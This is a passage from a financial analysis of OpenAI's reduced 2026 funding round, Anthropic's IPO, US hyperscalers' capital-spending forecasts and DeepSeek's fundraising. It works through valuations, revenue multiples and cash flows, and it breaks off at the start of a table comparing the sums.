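The $1.25 trillion valuation is still weaker evidence of OpenAI's value than a price set by many independent buyers. Several of the expected investors already owned shares, and a high price in a new round raises the stated value of the shares they already held. SoftBank's $30 billion from March would be worth about $43 billion at the autumn price. An existing investor might put in more money partly to support the price, even if it would not have bought at $1.25 trillion without an earlier stake. There is no direct evidence that SoftBank or anyone else reasoned this way, but the adviser's remark about arm twisting suggests that existing investors had to be persuaded.

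The same double position may explain why, according to Kitson, some backers were irritated that OpenAI presented the lower valuation as an advantage to them. A lower price benefits someone buying OpenAI shares for the first time. An existing shareholder also gets the new shares more cheaply, but has to accept a lower value for the old ones than OpenAI had led it to expect.

### The fall in AI shares

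The simplest explanation for the smaller round is that investors became less willing to invest in AI companies in general. On October 30, the day of the deadline, the Nasdaq index fell 2.9% and the Nasdaq 100, which covers its largest nonfinancial companies, 3.5%. Alphabet's shares had fallen 12% the day before, after it reported its results.

Falling share prices can make a private round harder to raise. Investors value a private company partly by the prices of similar listed ones, and a weak market lowers the price they can hope to get when they sell their shares after a listing. Many funds also limit the proportion of their money they hold in private companies. When their listed shares lose value, their private holdings become a larger part of the total, which leaves less room to buy more.

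The timing fits this explanation for the smaller target, since investors reduced their commitments in the same week that the shares fell. It fits the lower valuation less well. On October 30 the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its October 6 record close, so it had been about 5% below before that day's fall. Most of the week's losses came after October 22, so the market had probably fallen by less than 5% when OpenAI lowered its valuation by 11%. Investors had also offered a valuation of only $1.2 trillion in mid-September, three weeks before the market peaked. OpenAI ended up within about 4% of that offer, so it seems to have accepted roughly what investors thought the company was worth all along.

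A far more severe fall came on November 5, when the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks American chip stocks, lost 12.25%, its worst day since March 2020, according to Rastogi's *Dead Load* (2026). OpenAI had cut its target six days earlier, so this fall could not have caused the cut. Investors who had already committed still paid their $11 billion on November 6, but the fall may well have deterred those who were still deciding about the remaining $9 billion.

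Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, links the wider downturn to worries about AI spending and to a possible regulatory crackdown after the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections. The elections, too, came after the cut in the target.

Rastogi, a former portfolio manager, argues that the AI boom itself created the pressure on AI shares. In his view, the largest companies have promised to pay for far more chips, buildings and leases than their cash flow can cover, so they depend on investors to buy new bonds and shares. A lower share price then makes the business harder to finance. He wrote mainly about the hyperscalers, but OpenAI depends even more on new money because its operations use more cash than they bring in.

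Some of the market-wide fall was also a reaction to bad news about OpenAI. AI shares fell on October 8, two days after the Nasdaq's record, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than investors had believed. A report of flat revenue at OpenAI contributed to another fall on December 4. Shares of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost 12% that day and Nvidia's lost 8%, although its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee also hurt Nvidia's shares.

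### Doubts about OpenAI's revenue and price

OpenAI usually reports its sales as annualized revenue, or revenue run rate. In its simplest form, this is the revenue from a short period scaled up to a full year. A company with $4.2 billion in revenue last month has annualized revenue of about $50 billion, regardless of its revenue over the past twelve months. The measure is useful for a fast-growing business, but there is no standard way to calculate it, and one unusually good month can distort it.

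OpenAI's version leaves more room for judgment. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as combining the money from active subscriptions with a projection, based on recent use, of how much customers will use its products over a year. If a business customer runs an unusually large project in one month, such a projection may treat the extra use as permanent. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

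This became a problem in September, when OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month before, according to Landymore. Deutscher describes the $50 billion as "net" revenue, so the gap may be partly due to the higher figure including money that OpenAI passes on to partners. If so, OpenAI would not have lost $20 billion of business, but investors would still have good reason to trust its figures less.

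The lower figure also made the shares look more expensive. If the original price of $1.5 trillion rested on nearly $70 billion of annualized revenue, OpenAI was asking investors to pay about 21 times its revenue:

$1,500 billion ÷ $70 billion ≈ 21

$1,250 billion ÷ $50 billion = 25

After the revenue revision and the cut in valuation to $1.25 trillion, investors were paying 25 times revenue. Getting back to 21 times would have required a valuation of about $1.07 trillion, so the cut, though it looks substantial, did not fully make up for the lower revenue figure. This is probably the best reason to think that doubts about the price would have hurt the round even in a calm market.

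OpenAI has responded to these doubts by pointing to its growth. It told the Financial Times that annualized revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, and that annualized revenue from business customers doubled. It also has 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of whom pay. The company expects revenue to rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027.

The 77% growth figure makes more sense as growth within the third quarter than as growth over a year, which is how Deutscher gives it. Annualized revenue would then have risen from about $28 billion at the end of June to $50 billion at the end of September. If it rose steadily, OpenAI would have earned about $9.8 billion in the quarter. Staying at a $50 billion annual rate would add $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, leaving $12.7 billion of the full-year forecast of $35 billion to come from the first half. That implies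 an average annualized rate of about $25 billion in the first half, which is plausible if the rate reached $28 billion in June. If the 77% covered a full year, annualized revenue would already have been $28 billion in September 2025 and would have had to shrink before growing again.

This calculation also agrees with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said in November that growth was slow in the first half of the year and picked up after GPT-5.6 Sol was released in June. OpenAI's coding tools and its productivity app, ChatGPT Work, also contributed.

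Revenue did grow very fast in the third quarter, but the growth did not continue. The Wall Street Journal reported on December 4 that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal plan. That implies a plan of around $62 billion. The newspaper's sources blamed much of the weakness on a poor reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. That can explain only part of it, because the model came out in November and revenue had been flat since the end of September. Landymore adds that existing customers had not increased their spending.

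News of the plateau came too late to explain why investors held back in October. Investors with access to the company's monthly figures may have known about it by late November, when OpenAI was trying to raise the remaining $9 billion. Two months of almost no growth, in October and November, do not establish a trend in a business whose sales jumped after its last successful model, but they do make the forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 look ambitious. If OpenAI started January at an annualized $50 billion and grew by the same amount each month, it would have to add about $9 billion in annualized revenue a month and end the year near $160 billion to meet that forecast.

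OpenAI responded to the Wall Street Journal's report by describing its advertising business as "scaling rapidly" and pointing to new opportunities in cybersecurity. Its spokesperson told Forlini that the company was becoming more diversified and was still early in realizing the technology's economic potential. These statements don't contradict the report that total revenue was flat, and OpenAI's detailed growth figures are all from the third quarter, before the plateau.

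Investors also worried about costs. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest reported quarter was about $13.5 billion, including non-cash stock compensation for employees. If revenue was about $9.8 billion, OpenAI had around $2.40 of operating costs for every dollar of revenue. The doubts about revenue and spending reinforced each other, because losses this large are much harder to accept when revenue has stopped growing than when investors expect it to triple in a year.

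### Anthropic's offering as a rival for capital

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest rival, spent the autumn preparing to sell shares to the public. Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted to finish its round before Anthropic listed because both companies draw on similar investors. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, four days before OpenAI's deadline, and completed the largest initial public offering in history on November 19.

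Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its IPO. Faisal gives more than $100 billion, but the Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, put the base offering at 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion. That is four times OpenAI's reduced target, and about a ninth of it would have filled the $9 billion gap in OpenAI's round.

"The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times. If so, investors might have used up a fixed budget for AI companies on Anthropic, or they might have compared the two businesses and decided that Anthropic was the better investment.

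The idea of a fixed amount has some merit. Many funds limit how much they put into a single industry, and buyers who expected a large offering in November had reason to hold back cash in October. Listed shares are also easier to sell, while an investor in OpenAI's round has to find a private buyer or wait for the company to list. But investors who were only short of cash could still have put a small sum into OpenAI, so a shortage of cash doesn't explain why the adviser's clients showed no interest at all.

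There is more evidence that investors compared the companies, and the prospectus made the comparison much easier. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times that of a year earlier. Its latest quarterly operating loss was roughly $567 million, about a twenty-fourth of OpenAI's. Kitson notes that OpenAI lost more in that quarter than Anthropic had in its entire history, and some investors concluded that the two should be valued differently. OpenAI could respond only with selected figures, which investors had already learned to question.

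Anthropic's share sale also suggests that the fall in the market does not fully explain OpenAI's smaller round. Anthropic sold its whole $81 billion offering two weeks after the worst day for chip stocks in more than six years. Investors did insist on a lower price, and Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion when earlier expectations had been near $2 trillion. In early November, some of its own investors had doubted that it could get even $1.5 trillion, and one had suggested something closer to $1 trillion.

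The dates and prices suggest that doubts about OpenAI's price came first and mattered most. Investors were offering less than OpenAI wanted before the market fell and before Anthropic published its prospectus. The weak market helps explain why some of them reduced their commitments in the last week of October. Anthropic's prospectus gave investors an alternative and made OpenAI's losses look worse. No one outside the negotiations can measure how much each factor contributed, because the same investors were reacting to all three within a few days.

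At the beginning of December, the Financial Times was still reporting that Anthropic's lower-than-expected valuation made it harder for OpenAI to defend its own. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) describes how Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of listing. By December 4, they were 45% above it, valuing the company at about $2.2 trillion, more than the $2 trillion hoped for early on. If Anthropic's low valuation was making it harder for OpenAI to raise money, the remaining $9 billion should now be easier to raise. If investors still stay away, their doubts are more likely to be about OpenAI itself.

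### What the missing money means for OpenAI

OpenAI can manage for some time without the rest of the round. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, or $3.75 billion a month, which is more than it had planned. The missing $9 billion would cover less than two and a half months at that rate. A source familiar with the company's finances told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last nearly three years at the 2026 rate.

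However, the $130 billion figure comes from a single unnamed source, and "on its balance sheet" could include assets that OpenAI cannot readily spend. Its spending may also grow quickly, because it has signed very large contracts for chips and data centers. Borrowing could cover some of this, but Kitson says affordable loans are hard to get because OpenAI has no official credit rating. The company therefore still needs investors to buy its shares.

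The largest sale of those shares will probably be OpenAI's own listing, which it now plans for the first half of 2027. Dina reported on October 31, almost three weeks before Anthropic's offering, that OpenAI planned to list in 2027, although Kitson presents the delay as a consequence of that offering. A difficult private round makes it harder to set a high price for the listing, since buyers will know that OpenAI could not easily sell $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Financial Times' commentators still thought it too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

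Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment toward AI companies improves. That would leave autumn buyers with a paper loss, while those who bought in March would still have a gain unless the price fell to almost a third below the autumn level.

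## The five US hyperscalers: $729 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion from 2027

While OpenAI was trying to fill its autumn round, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were together spending more than $2 billion a day on data centers, chips and other long-lived equipment. ICICI Bank Research expects those four companies and Oracle to spend $729 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion a year from 2027. ICICI's method and how it divided the total among the companies can't be checked, so the companies' own guidance is better evidence of what they will spend.

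### What the companies plan to spend in 2026

Four of the five companies updated or confirmed their guidance when they reported third-quarter results in late October. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) lists the figures.

| Company | 2026 capex guidance | Change in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | None reported |
| Alphabet | $195 billion to $205 billion | None |
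| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Down from $175 billion |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | Low end up from $130 billion |
| Total | $720 billion to $740 billion | |

The October changes lower the combined forecast by a net $2.5 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, and Meta raised the low end of its range, which adds $2.5 billion to the midpoint. Alphabet had made a much larger change in July, raising its forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Analysts had expected an average of $187.8 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). About 60% of Alphabet's capital spending goes to servers and the rest to data centers and networking equipment.

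Most of the year's spending had already happened by the end of October, so the guidance is fairly reliable. The main uncertainty is Alphabet's final quarter. Its capex was $35.7 billion in the first quarter, $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), a total of $132 billion. To reach its guidance, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December. Even the low end would take an increase of nearly $12 billion in one quarter, and its largest quarterly increase in the past year was a little over $9 billion, so it could easily finish slightly below its range.

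Oracle is harder to add because its financial year ends in May, but its spending can be estimated indirectly. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the American fund manager Vanguard, puts the average of analysts' forecasts for 2026 at $777 billion. The chart does not name the companies. If they are the same five, subtracting the $730 billion midpoint for the other four leaves about $47 billion for Oracle.

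### Why $729 billion looks low

The ICICI estimate for all five companies is almost equal to the midpoint of the guidance for the four excluding Oracle. If Oracle spends about $47 billion, the estimate is about $48 billion, or 6%, too low.

ICICI may have made or collected its figures earlier in the year. Subtracting Oracle's $47 billion from the $729 billion leaves $682 billion for the other four. Their guidance rose from around $650 billion early in the year to about $730 billion now, so it must have passed $682 billion at some point. That was probably before the end of July, because *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) was by then reporting expected spending of $745 billion for the year.

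Financial years could produce a gap of the same size. Microsoft's 2026 financial year ran from July 2025 to June 2026. When spending is rising fast, a year that starts six months earlier contains much less of it. Alphabet's quarterly figures give an idea of how much:

July 2025 to June 2026: $24.0 billion + $27.9 billion + $35.7 billion + $44.9 billion = $132.4 billion

January to December 2026: about $200 billion

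Spending in the earlier twelve months is 34% lower. If Microsoft's spending had followed the same path as Alphabet's, using Microsoft's financial year would reduce its $170 billion by about $57 billion, more than enough to explain the gap. Microsoft's spending has probably grown more slowly than Alphabet's, so the reduction would be smaller. Using Oracle's financial year would lower the total slightly further.

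The treatment of leases may also affect the total. Under a finance lease, a company rents an asset for most of its useful life and accounts for it much like a purchase. Meta includes the principal it repays on such leases in its capex, while Rijo's figures for Alphabet cover only purchases. Leaving these leases out for every company gives a lower total. The size of this effect is unclear, but the choice of definition can visibly change the result. Two days after EconoTimes added up the four companies' guidance to at most $740 billion, *AI capex boom* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, put the same four at close to $750 billion.

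The $729 billion may also be a total for four companies, excluding Oracle, that someone mislabeled. The match with the midpoint is suspiciously close but may be a coincidence.

An early date seems the most likely explanation, because the guidance did pass through the required level and this explanation doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake. Whatever the reason, $729 billion is a conservative estimate for 2026, and $770 billion to $780 billion would fit the October guidance better.

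### Other forecasts

Forecasts of hyperscaler spending range from $660 billion to nearly $1 trillion for 2026, and from $800 billion to more than $1.5 trillion for 2027. Most of this spread comes from what each forecaster counts and when.

The investment bank Jefferies has the lowest forecast for 2027. It expected major American technology companies to spend about $700 billion on AI in 2026 and $800 billion in 2027, according to The Tribune's *Tech giants ramp up AI spending but returns remain uncertain*. "AI-related" capex should be narrower than total capex, since Amazon, for instance, also builds warehouses, but writers often use the terms interchangeably. Business Standard calls its $750 billion figure AI-related, even though it exceeds the four companies' total planned capex.

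TrendForce's 2026 figure of $957 billion is at the high end because it includes ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as well as ICICI's five companies. TrendForce expects the nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It has raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%.

Goldman Sachs covers a group closer to ICICI's. In September its strategists forecast that the five largest American hyperscalers would increase their spending by more than half in 2027, to $1.2 trillion, as الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) reported. This implies they expected less than $800 billion for 2026, another sign that the five companies' true 2026 total is above $729 billion, but not by much. The credit research firm CreditSights put it at about $750 billion.

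Two other forecasts for 2027 are higher. S&P Global Ratings expects more than $1.3 trillion, while the Swiss bank UBS expects AI investment worldwide to reach $1.4 trillion, according to webindia123's *AI investment to rise to USD 1.4 trillion in 2027* (2026). The UBS figure also includes spending by companies that are not hyperscalers.

| Forecaster | Date | What the forecast covers | 2026 | 2027 |
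|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICICI Bank Research | Not known | Five US hyperscalers, capex | $729 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Patience | February 2026 | Same five, capex | $660–690 billion | Not given |
| Jefferies | 2026 | Major US technology companies, AI-related capex | About $700 billion | About $800 billion |
| CreditSights | Not known | Same five, capex | About $750 billion | Not given |
| Goldman Sachs | September 2026 | Five largest US hyperscalers, AI infrastructure | Under $800 billion (implied) | $1.2 trillion |
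| TrendForce | October 14, 2026 | Nine companies, four of them Chinese, capex | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
| Vanguard (analysts' average) | Not known | Unnamed hyperscalers, capex | $777 billion | About $1.1 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | Not known | Hyperscaler spending | Not given | Over $1.3 trillion |
| UBS | November 2026 | AI investment worldwide | Not given | $1.4 trillion |

Jefferies' forecast of $800 billion for 2027 now looks out of date. According to Business Standard, the four largest spenders' guidance implies capex of $232 billion in the last quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would spend $928 billion in a year, so they would have to cut back by about 14% to match the forecast.

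### What "above $1 trillion" rests on

By the same calculation, ICICI's forecast of more than $1 trillion requires less growth than it seems to. Adding $47 billion for Oracle to the $928 billion gives $975 billion, so the five companies would pass $1 trillion in 2027 if their average spending were only about 3% above the rate planned for the end of 2026.

That depends on their reaching the planned rate. The four spent $207 billion in the third quarter. If their spending stayed at that level, it would total $828 billion over a year, or $875 billion with Oracle, and the five would need to increase it by 14% to reach $1 trillion. That is still a modest increase for companies whose quarterly spending has risen 83% in a year.

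Alphabet has given the most specific forecast for 2027. It expects to spend about $300 billion, compared with $200 billion in 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Its extra $100 billion alone would take the total for the five from about $777 billion to $877 billion. How much the other four would have to add depends on the forecast:

| Total for the five in 2027 | Spending by the four besides Alphabet | Increase over 2026 |
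|---|---|---|
| $1.0 trillion | $700 billion | 21% |
| $1.1 trillion (analysts' average) | $800 billion | 39% |
| $1.2 trillion (Goldman Sachs) | $900 billion | 56% |

The lowest of these totals looks likely. For the Goldman Sachs forecast to be right, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle as a group would have to increase their capital spending slightly faster than Alphabet plans to, and they have not published figures that support such an increase.

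Several companies reported lower capex or forecasts in October than analysts had expected, but this barely weakens the $1 trillion forecast. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, below the $55.1 billion analysts had predicted, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet财报* (2026). It kept its full-year forecast and repeated that it would spend more than $300 billion in 2027. This suggests that Alphabet plans to make up the shortfall by the end of the year, so late deliveries or slow construction seem more likely causes than weaker demand. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction does lower spending for 2026, but it is less than 1% of the five companies' total, and Microsoft may have moved the money into 2027.

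In July, analysts underestimated the midpoint of Alphabet's new capex guidance by about $12 billion, more than three times the amount by which they overestimated its third-quarter capex.

Even if the companies reach $1 trillion, part of the increase will come from higher prices, so 50% growth in capex means less than 50% growth in equipment. EconoTimes reported that TrendForce expects AI server revenue to approach $920 billion in 2027, partly because more expensive components are raising the average price of a server rack.

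ICICI's phrase "from 2027" implies that spending will stay above $1 trillion, which is much less certain than reaching it once. By early July, many on Wall Street already expected American AI spending to exceed $1 trillion, according to *Wall Street expects US artificial intelligence spending to top $1 trillion* (Ramesh, 2026). In Vanguard's chart, the analysts' average stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year after 2027, until 2030. Spending would suddenly level off after almost doubling in 2026 and growing by two fifths in 2027.

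The forecasts for 2026 to 2030 add up to about $5.4 trillion. In June, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would cost the big technology companies a similar amount, $5.3 trillion, by 2030, according to Business Today's *Big Tech's AI bill could reach $5.3 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The agreement is not very strong evidence, because no hyperscaler has published guidance for 2028 or later and the forecasters are all extrapolating from the same few years of rapid growth. A plateau in the forecasts may also just mean that analysts do not know whether spending will rise or fall.

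### How the companies pay for it

According to Jefferies, capital spending took 41% of operating cash flow at companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2023, and will take 92% in 2026. Business Standard reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. Only Microsoft's free cash flow was positive.

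Alphabet's accounts show how a very profitable company can run short of cash. In the third quarter it earned $26.2 billion for its shareholders, but its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion:

$42.3 billion of operating cash flow − $51.4 billion of capex = −$9.1 billion

Profit and cash differ because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years a company uses it, as a yearly charge called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the quarter, less than a sixth of what it spent on new equipment. The remaining cost will reduce its profits in later years.

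Capex caused only part of the shortfall. Operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier, even though operating income rose 30%, because Alphabet had more money tied up in unpaid customer bills, inventory and similar items. Rijo calculates that these changes reduced cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with the same quarter of 2025. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. Some of that money may come back within a few quarters.

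Alphabet put $11 billion into inventory in the first nine months of 2026. It does not explain why, but it has begun to sell other companies complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. Chips count as capex if Alphabet installs them in its own data centers and as inventory if it holds them for sale. If the new inventory is mostly TPUs, the capex figure leaves out a growing part of what the company spends on AI hardware.

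To cover the shortfall, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter. The total of $41.1 billion was $32 billion more than it needed at the time. Alphabet probably raised the extra money for the fourth quarter, when capex of $63 billion to $73 billion would leave another shortfall of $21 billion to $31 billion if operating cash flow stayed the same.

The share sales are the bigger change. For years Alphabet used spare cash to buy back its own shares, which leaves each remaining shareholder with a larger part of the company. It bought back none in the third quarter. Gerut reports that Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. Business Standard describes the sale as planned, not completed, so Alphabet may be issuing the shares in stages. If so, the $12.4 billion is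 part of the $84.8 billion.

Alphabet has also borrowed heavily. Its long-term debt at the end of September was nearly six times as high as a year earlier, 凤凰网 reported. The debt started from a low level for a company of Alphabet's size, and operating cash flow of about $180 billion over the past twelve months gives lenders good reason to trust it. If that cash flow grows by 13%, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it will reach about $203 billion, close to $100 billion less than the $300 billion of capex in 2027. Alphabet can cover part of the gap from savings, but the rest has to come from lenders or buyers of new shares.

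Meta spent $34.9 billion on capex in the third quarter, or 54% of its revenue, compared with 40% at Alphabet. Meta also lacks a large cloud business whose customers could help pay for its data centers. Business Standard writes in an editorial that Meta is considering raising $95 billion by selling shares. It gives no source for the figure, which is therefore much less certain than Alphabet's completed sales.

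Some of this spending is already committed. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. This is about six times its operating cash flow over the past year. The commitments make the forecasts of high spending more believable, because a company cannot easily walk away from signed contracts, but they also make a mistake more expensive.

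### The dispute over returns

In August, Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026) argued that investors' main concern had shifted from whether the large technology companies could afford their AI infrastructure to whether its revenue would justify the cost. After the October results set off a sharp fall in technology shares, both questions were open again.

The best evidence for good returns is the growth of the cloud businesses. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion. Alphabet says customers want more computing power than its data centers can supply. Google Cloud's profit margin also widened to 36.2%, although investors had feared it had peaked. If the companies had built too much, one would expect them to cut prices to fill their data centers, which would narrow their margins. The technology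 analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, thinks investors punished Alphabet over a "how do we pay for it" problem when there was no shortage of demand.

That argument is convincing for the data centers already running, which Alphabet ordered when its spending was much lower. Google Cloud's operating profit in the third quarter was about $11 billion, and Alphabet's capex that quarter was almost five times as high. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the equipment Alphabet is buying now will earn money for years, but Alphabet still has to find customers for it in addition to those who fill the existing data centers.

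Sceptics point out how little of the cloud companies' revenue comes from AI so far. Business Today's *The AI reality check* (2026) reports that 85% of it still has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft, Google and Amazon had cloud revenue of $126 billion in the second quarter, so AI brought in roughly $19 billion:

15% × $126 billion = $18.9 billion a quarter, or about $76 billion a year

Goldman Sachs' strategists estimate that the five hyperscalers will need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their spending, roughly four times their AI revenue of $76 billion. If that revenue doubled every year, it would reach the break-even level in two years, which seems possible given how fast Google Cloud is growing. The $76 billion also leaves out the benefits of using AI in their own products, such as better-targeted advertisements at Meta.

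However, $300 billion may be too low a bar. If equipment is used for six years on average, Goldman's $1.2 trillion of spending in 2027 would add $200 billion a year in depreciation. With electricity, staff and interest included, $300 billion of annual revenue would cover little more than the costs of one year's purchases. If the companies kept spending $1.2 trillion every year, depreciation would eventually reach $1.2 trillion a year too. The annual bill for AI would be lower than this, because part of the capex serves other businesses and buildings last much longer than six years. Even so, $300 billion a year seems unlikely to support sustained spending above $1 trillion a year.

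The consultancy Bain & Company uses a test that requires $6 trillion of revenue, twenty times Goldman's figure. The two must be measuring different things, because different views about profit margins or chip prices cannot explain so wide a gap. One figure might cover five companies and the other a whole industry, or one might be for a single year and the other a total for several. Goldman's test is more useful for judging the hyperscalers because it covers the same companies as the spending.

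How long the equipment stays useful is one of the main points in dispute. A chip may work for many years, but customers may stop paying for it if a newer one does the same job with much less electricity and at a much lower cost. If this happens after three years rather than six, the yearly cost of the same purchases doubles. Chips are a large part of the spending, since servers account for about 60% of Alphabet's capex.

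Another worry is that AI may take revenue from the businesses paying for it. Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Google now answers many searches with a summary written by its AI model, Gemini, and people who see one click through to a website on only 8% of visits. Alphabet has acknowledged that this slowed its advertising growth, and it has begun to put more advertisements in the summaries. But its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says AI has led to the fastest growth in searches in five years. So far the slowdown seems to come from difficulty earning money from searches rather than from losing users, and Google may be able to fix that.

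Alphabet could also earn perhaps $75 billion from selling TPUs in 2027, according to reports that Business Standard cites. But this would not be a return on the $200 billion of capex, because the chips it sells don't go into its own data centers. Alphabet earns money on each of them once, through a different part of its business.

Even if demand for AI remains strong, the hyperscalers may not all benefit equally. Meta expects its AI investments to take longer to pay off than its established business, EconoTimes noted. The cloud providers can point to customer contracts and bills, although some of those customers are AI companies that pay with newly raised money.

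SBI Funds expects AI capex to average about 3.6% of US economic output between 2025 and 2032, compared with 1.1% for the dotcom boom in 2000 and 2.2% for the railroad boom of the 19th century, IANS reported. Jefferies puts the current level at about 2%, so SBI's comparison relies on spending that has mostly not happened yet. The size of a boom is also a poor guide to whether it will pay off. Railroads were still useful decades after many of the companies that built them had failed, while most of today's servers will be obsolete much sooner. Investors in AI therefore have much less time to recover their money.

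If revenue disappoints, the companies will probably cut their server orders first, because a half-finished data center is worth little. SBI Funds warned that doubts about AI revenue would make the spending harder to sustain at current financing costs, and that the effects would spread to American shares and economic growth. The hyperscalers were less exposed to this risk when they paid for nearly everything out of income, but Alphabet now has to raise tens of billions of dollars at a time from investors.

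## The three sums on a common scale

DeepSeek's second round would pay for about eight days of the capital spending that ICICI expects from the five American hyperscalers in 2026. OpenAI's autumn round would pay for ten days if it reaches its reduced target, and for five and a half days if it stops at the $11 billion investors had paid by early December.

In these figures, DeepSeek's 105.5 billion yuan is equal to $15.8 billion. The hyperscaler total is ICICI's $729 billion, although about $777 billion fits the companies' October guidance better. Using the higher total would change the results by about 6%, which hardly matters when the sums differ by a factor of about forty.

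### DeepSeek's money against OpenAI's

DeepSeek raised less than OpenAI was asking for and more than OpenAI has received:

$15.8 billion ÷ $20 billion = 79% of OpenAI's target

$15.8 billion ÷ $11 billion = 144% of the money OpenAI has in hand

OpenAI would overtake DeepSeek by raising another $4.8 billion, a little over half of what it has left to raise in this round. If the less reliable report of $15 billion for OpenAI is right, the two rounds are already almost the same size. Neither company has publicly confirmed its round, as EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) pointed out in OpenAI's case. DeepSeek's figure is the amount investors have committed, and some may not have paid yet.

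DeepSeek's second round is 13% of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March. DeepSeek's two 2026 rounds total about 156.5 billion yuan, or $23.4 billion. That is roughly a sixth of OpenAI's total for the year, which will be between $133 billion and $142 billion, depending on how the autumn round ends.

That fraction depends on which money counts as raised. Amazon made $35 billion of its March commitment conditional, and excluding that money reduces OpenAI's total so far to $98 billion and raises the fraction to 24%. Liang Wenfeng supplied 20 billion yuan of DeepSeek's June round. Excluding his money leaves about $20.4 billion from outside investors during the year, which is 15% of OpenAI's $133 billion. Any figure from 15% to 24% is defensible, and all of them are too low to support the impression from the October headlines that the two companies were raising similar amounts.

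### How much of each company the investors bought

| Round (2026) | New money | Post-money valuation | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| OpenAI, autumn, at full target | $20 billion | $1,250 billion | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek, June | 51 billion yuan | 350–400 billion yuan | 12.8–14.6% |
| DeepSeek, autumn | 105.5 billion yuan | 605.5 billion yuan | 17.4% |

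The autumn percentages stay the same to one decimal place under different versions of the valuations. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026) gave DeepSeek's valuation as about $75 billion before the new money. Adding $15.8 billion makes $90.8 billion, so the investors' share is again 17.4%. For OpenAI, AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) described the $1.25 trillion as a pre-money figure, while the Financial Times called it post-money. If AiSeek is right, the share sold is $20 billion out of $1,270 billion, which still rounds to 1.6%.

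The two rounds were similar in size but affected the companies' owners very differently. At its autumn valuation, OpenAI would have had to raise about $260 billion to sell as large a stake as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek could have sold 1.6% for about $1.2 billion.

The rounds also differ in size relative to each company's revenue. OpenAI's $20 billion is 40% of its annualized revenue of $50 billion, while DeepSeek's $15.8 billion is almost sixteen times the $1 billion of annualized revenue that Liang reported to investors in September. OpenAI needs its autumn round because its revenue, though large, does not cover its costs. If DeepSeek spends its new funds within a few years, it will have to fund itself mostly with investors' money unless its revenue grows very quickly.

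### Days of hyperscaler spending

At $729 billion a year, the five hyperscalers together spend $2 billion a day. At $1 trillion a year, they would spend $2.74 billion.

| Sum | At $729 billion a year | At $777 billion a year | At $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
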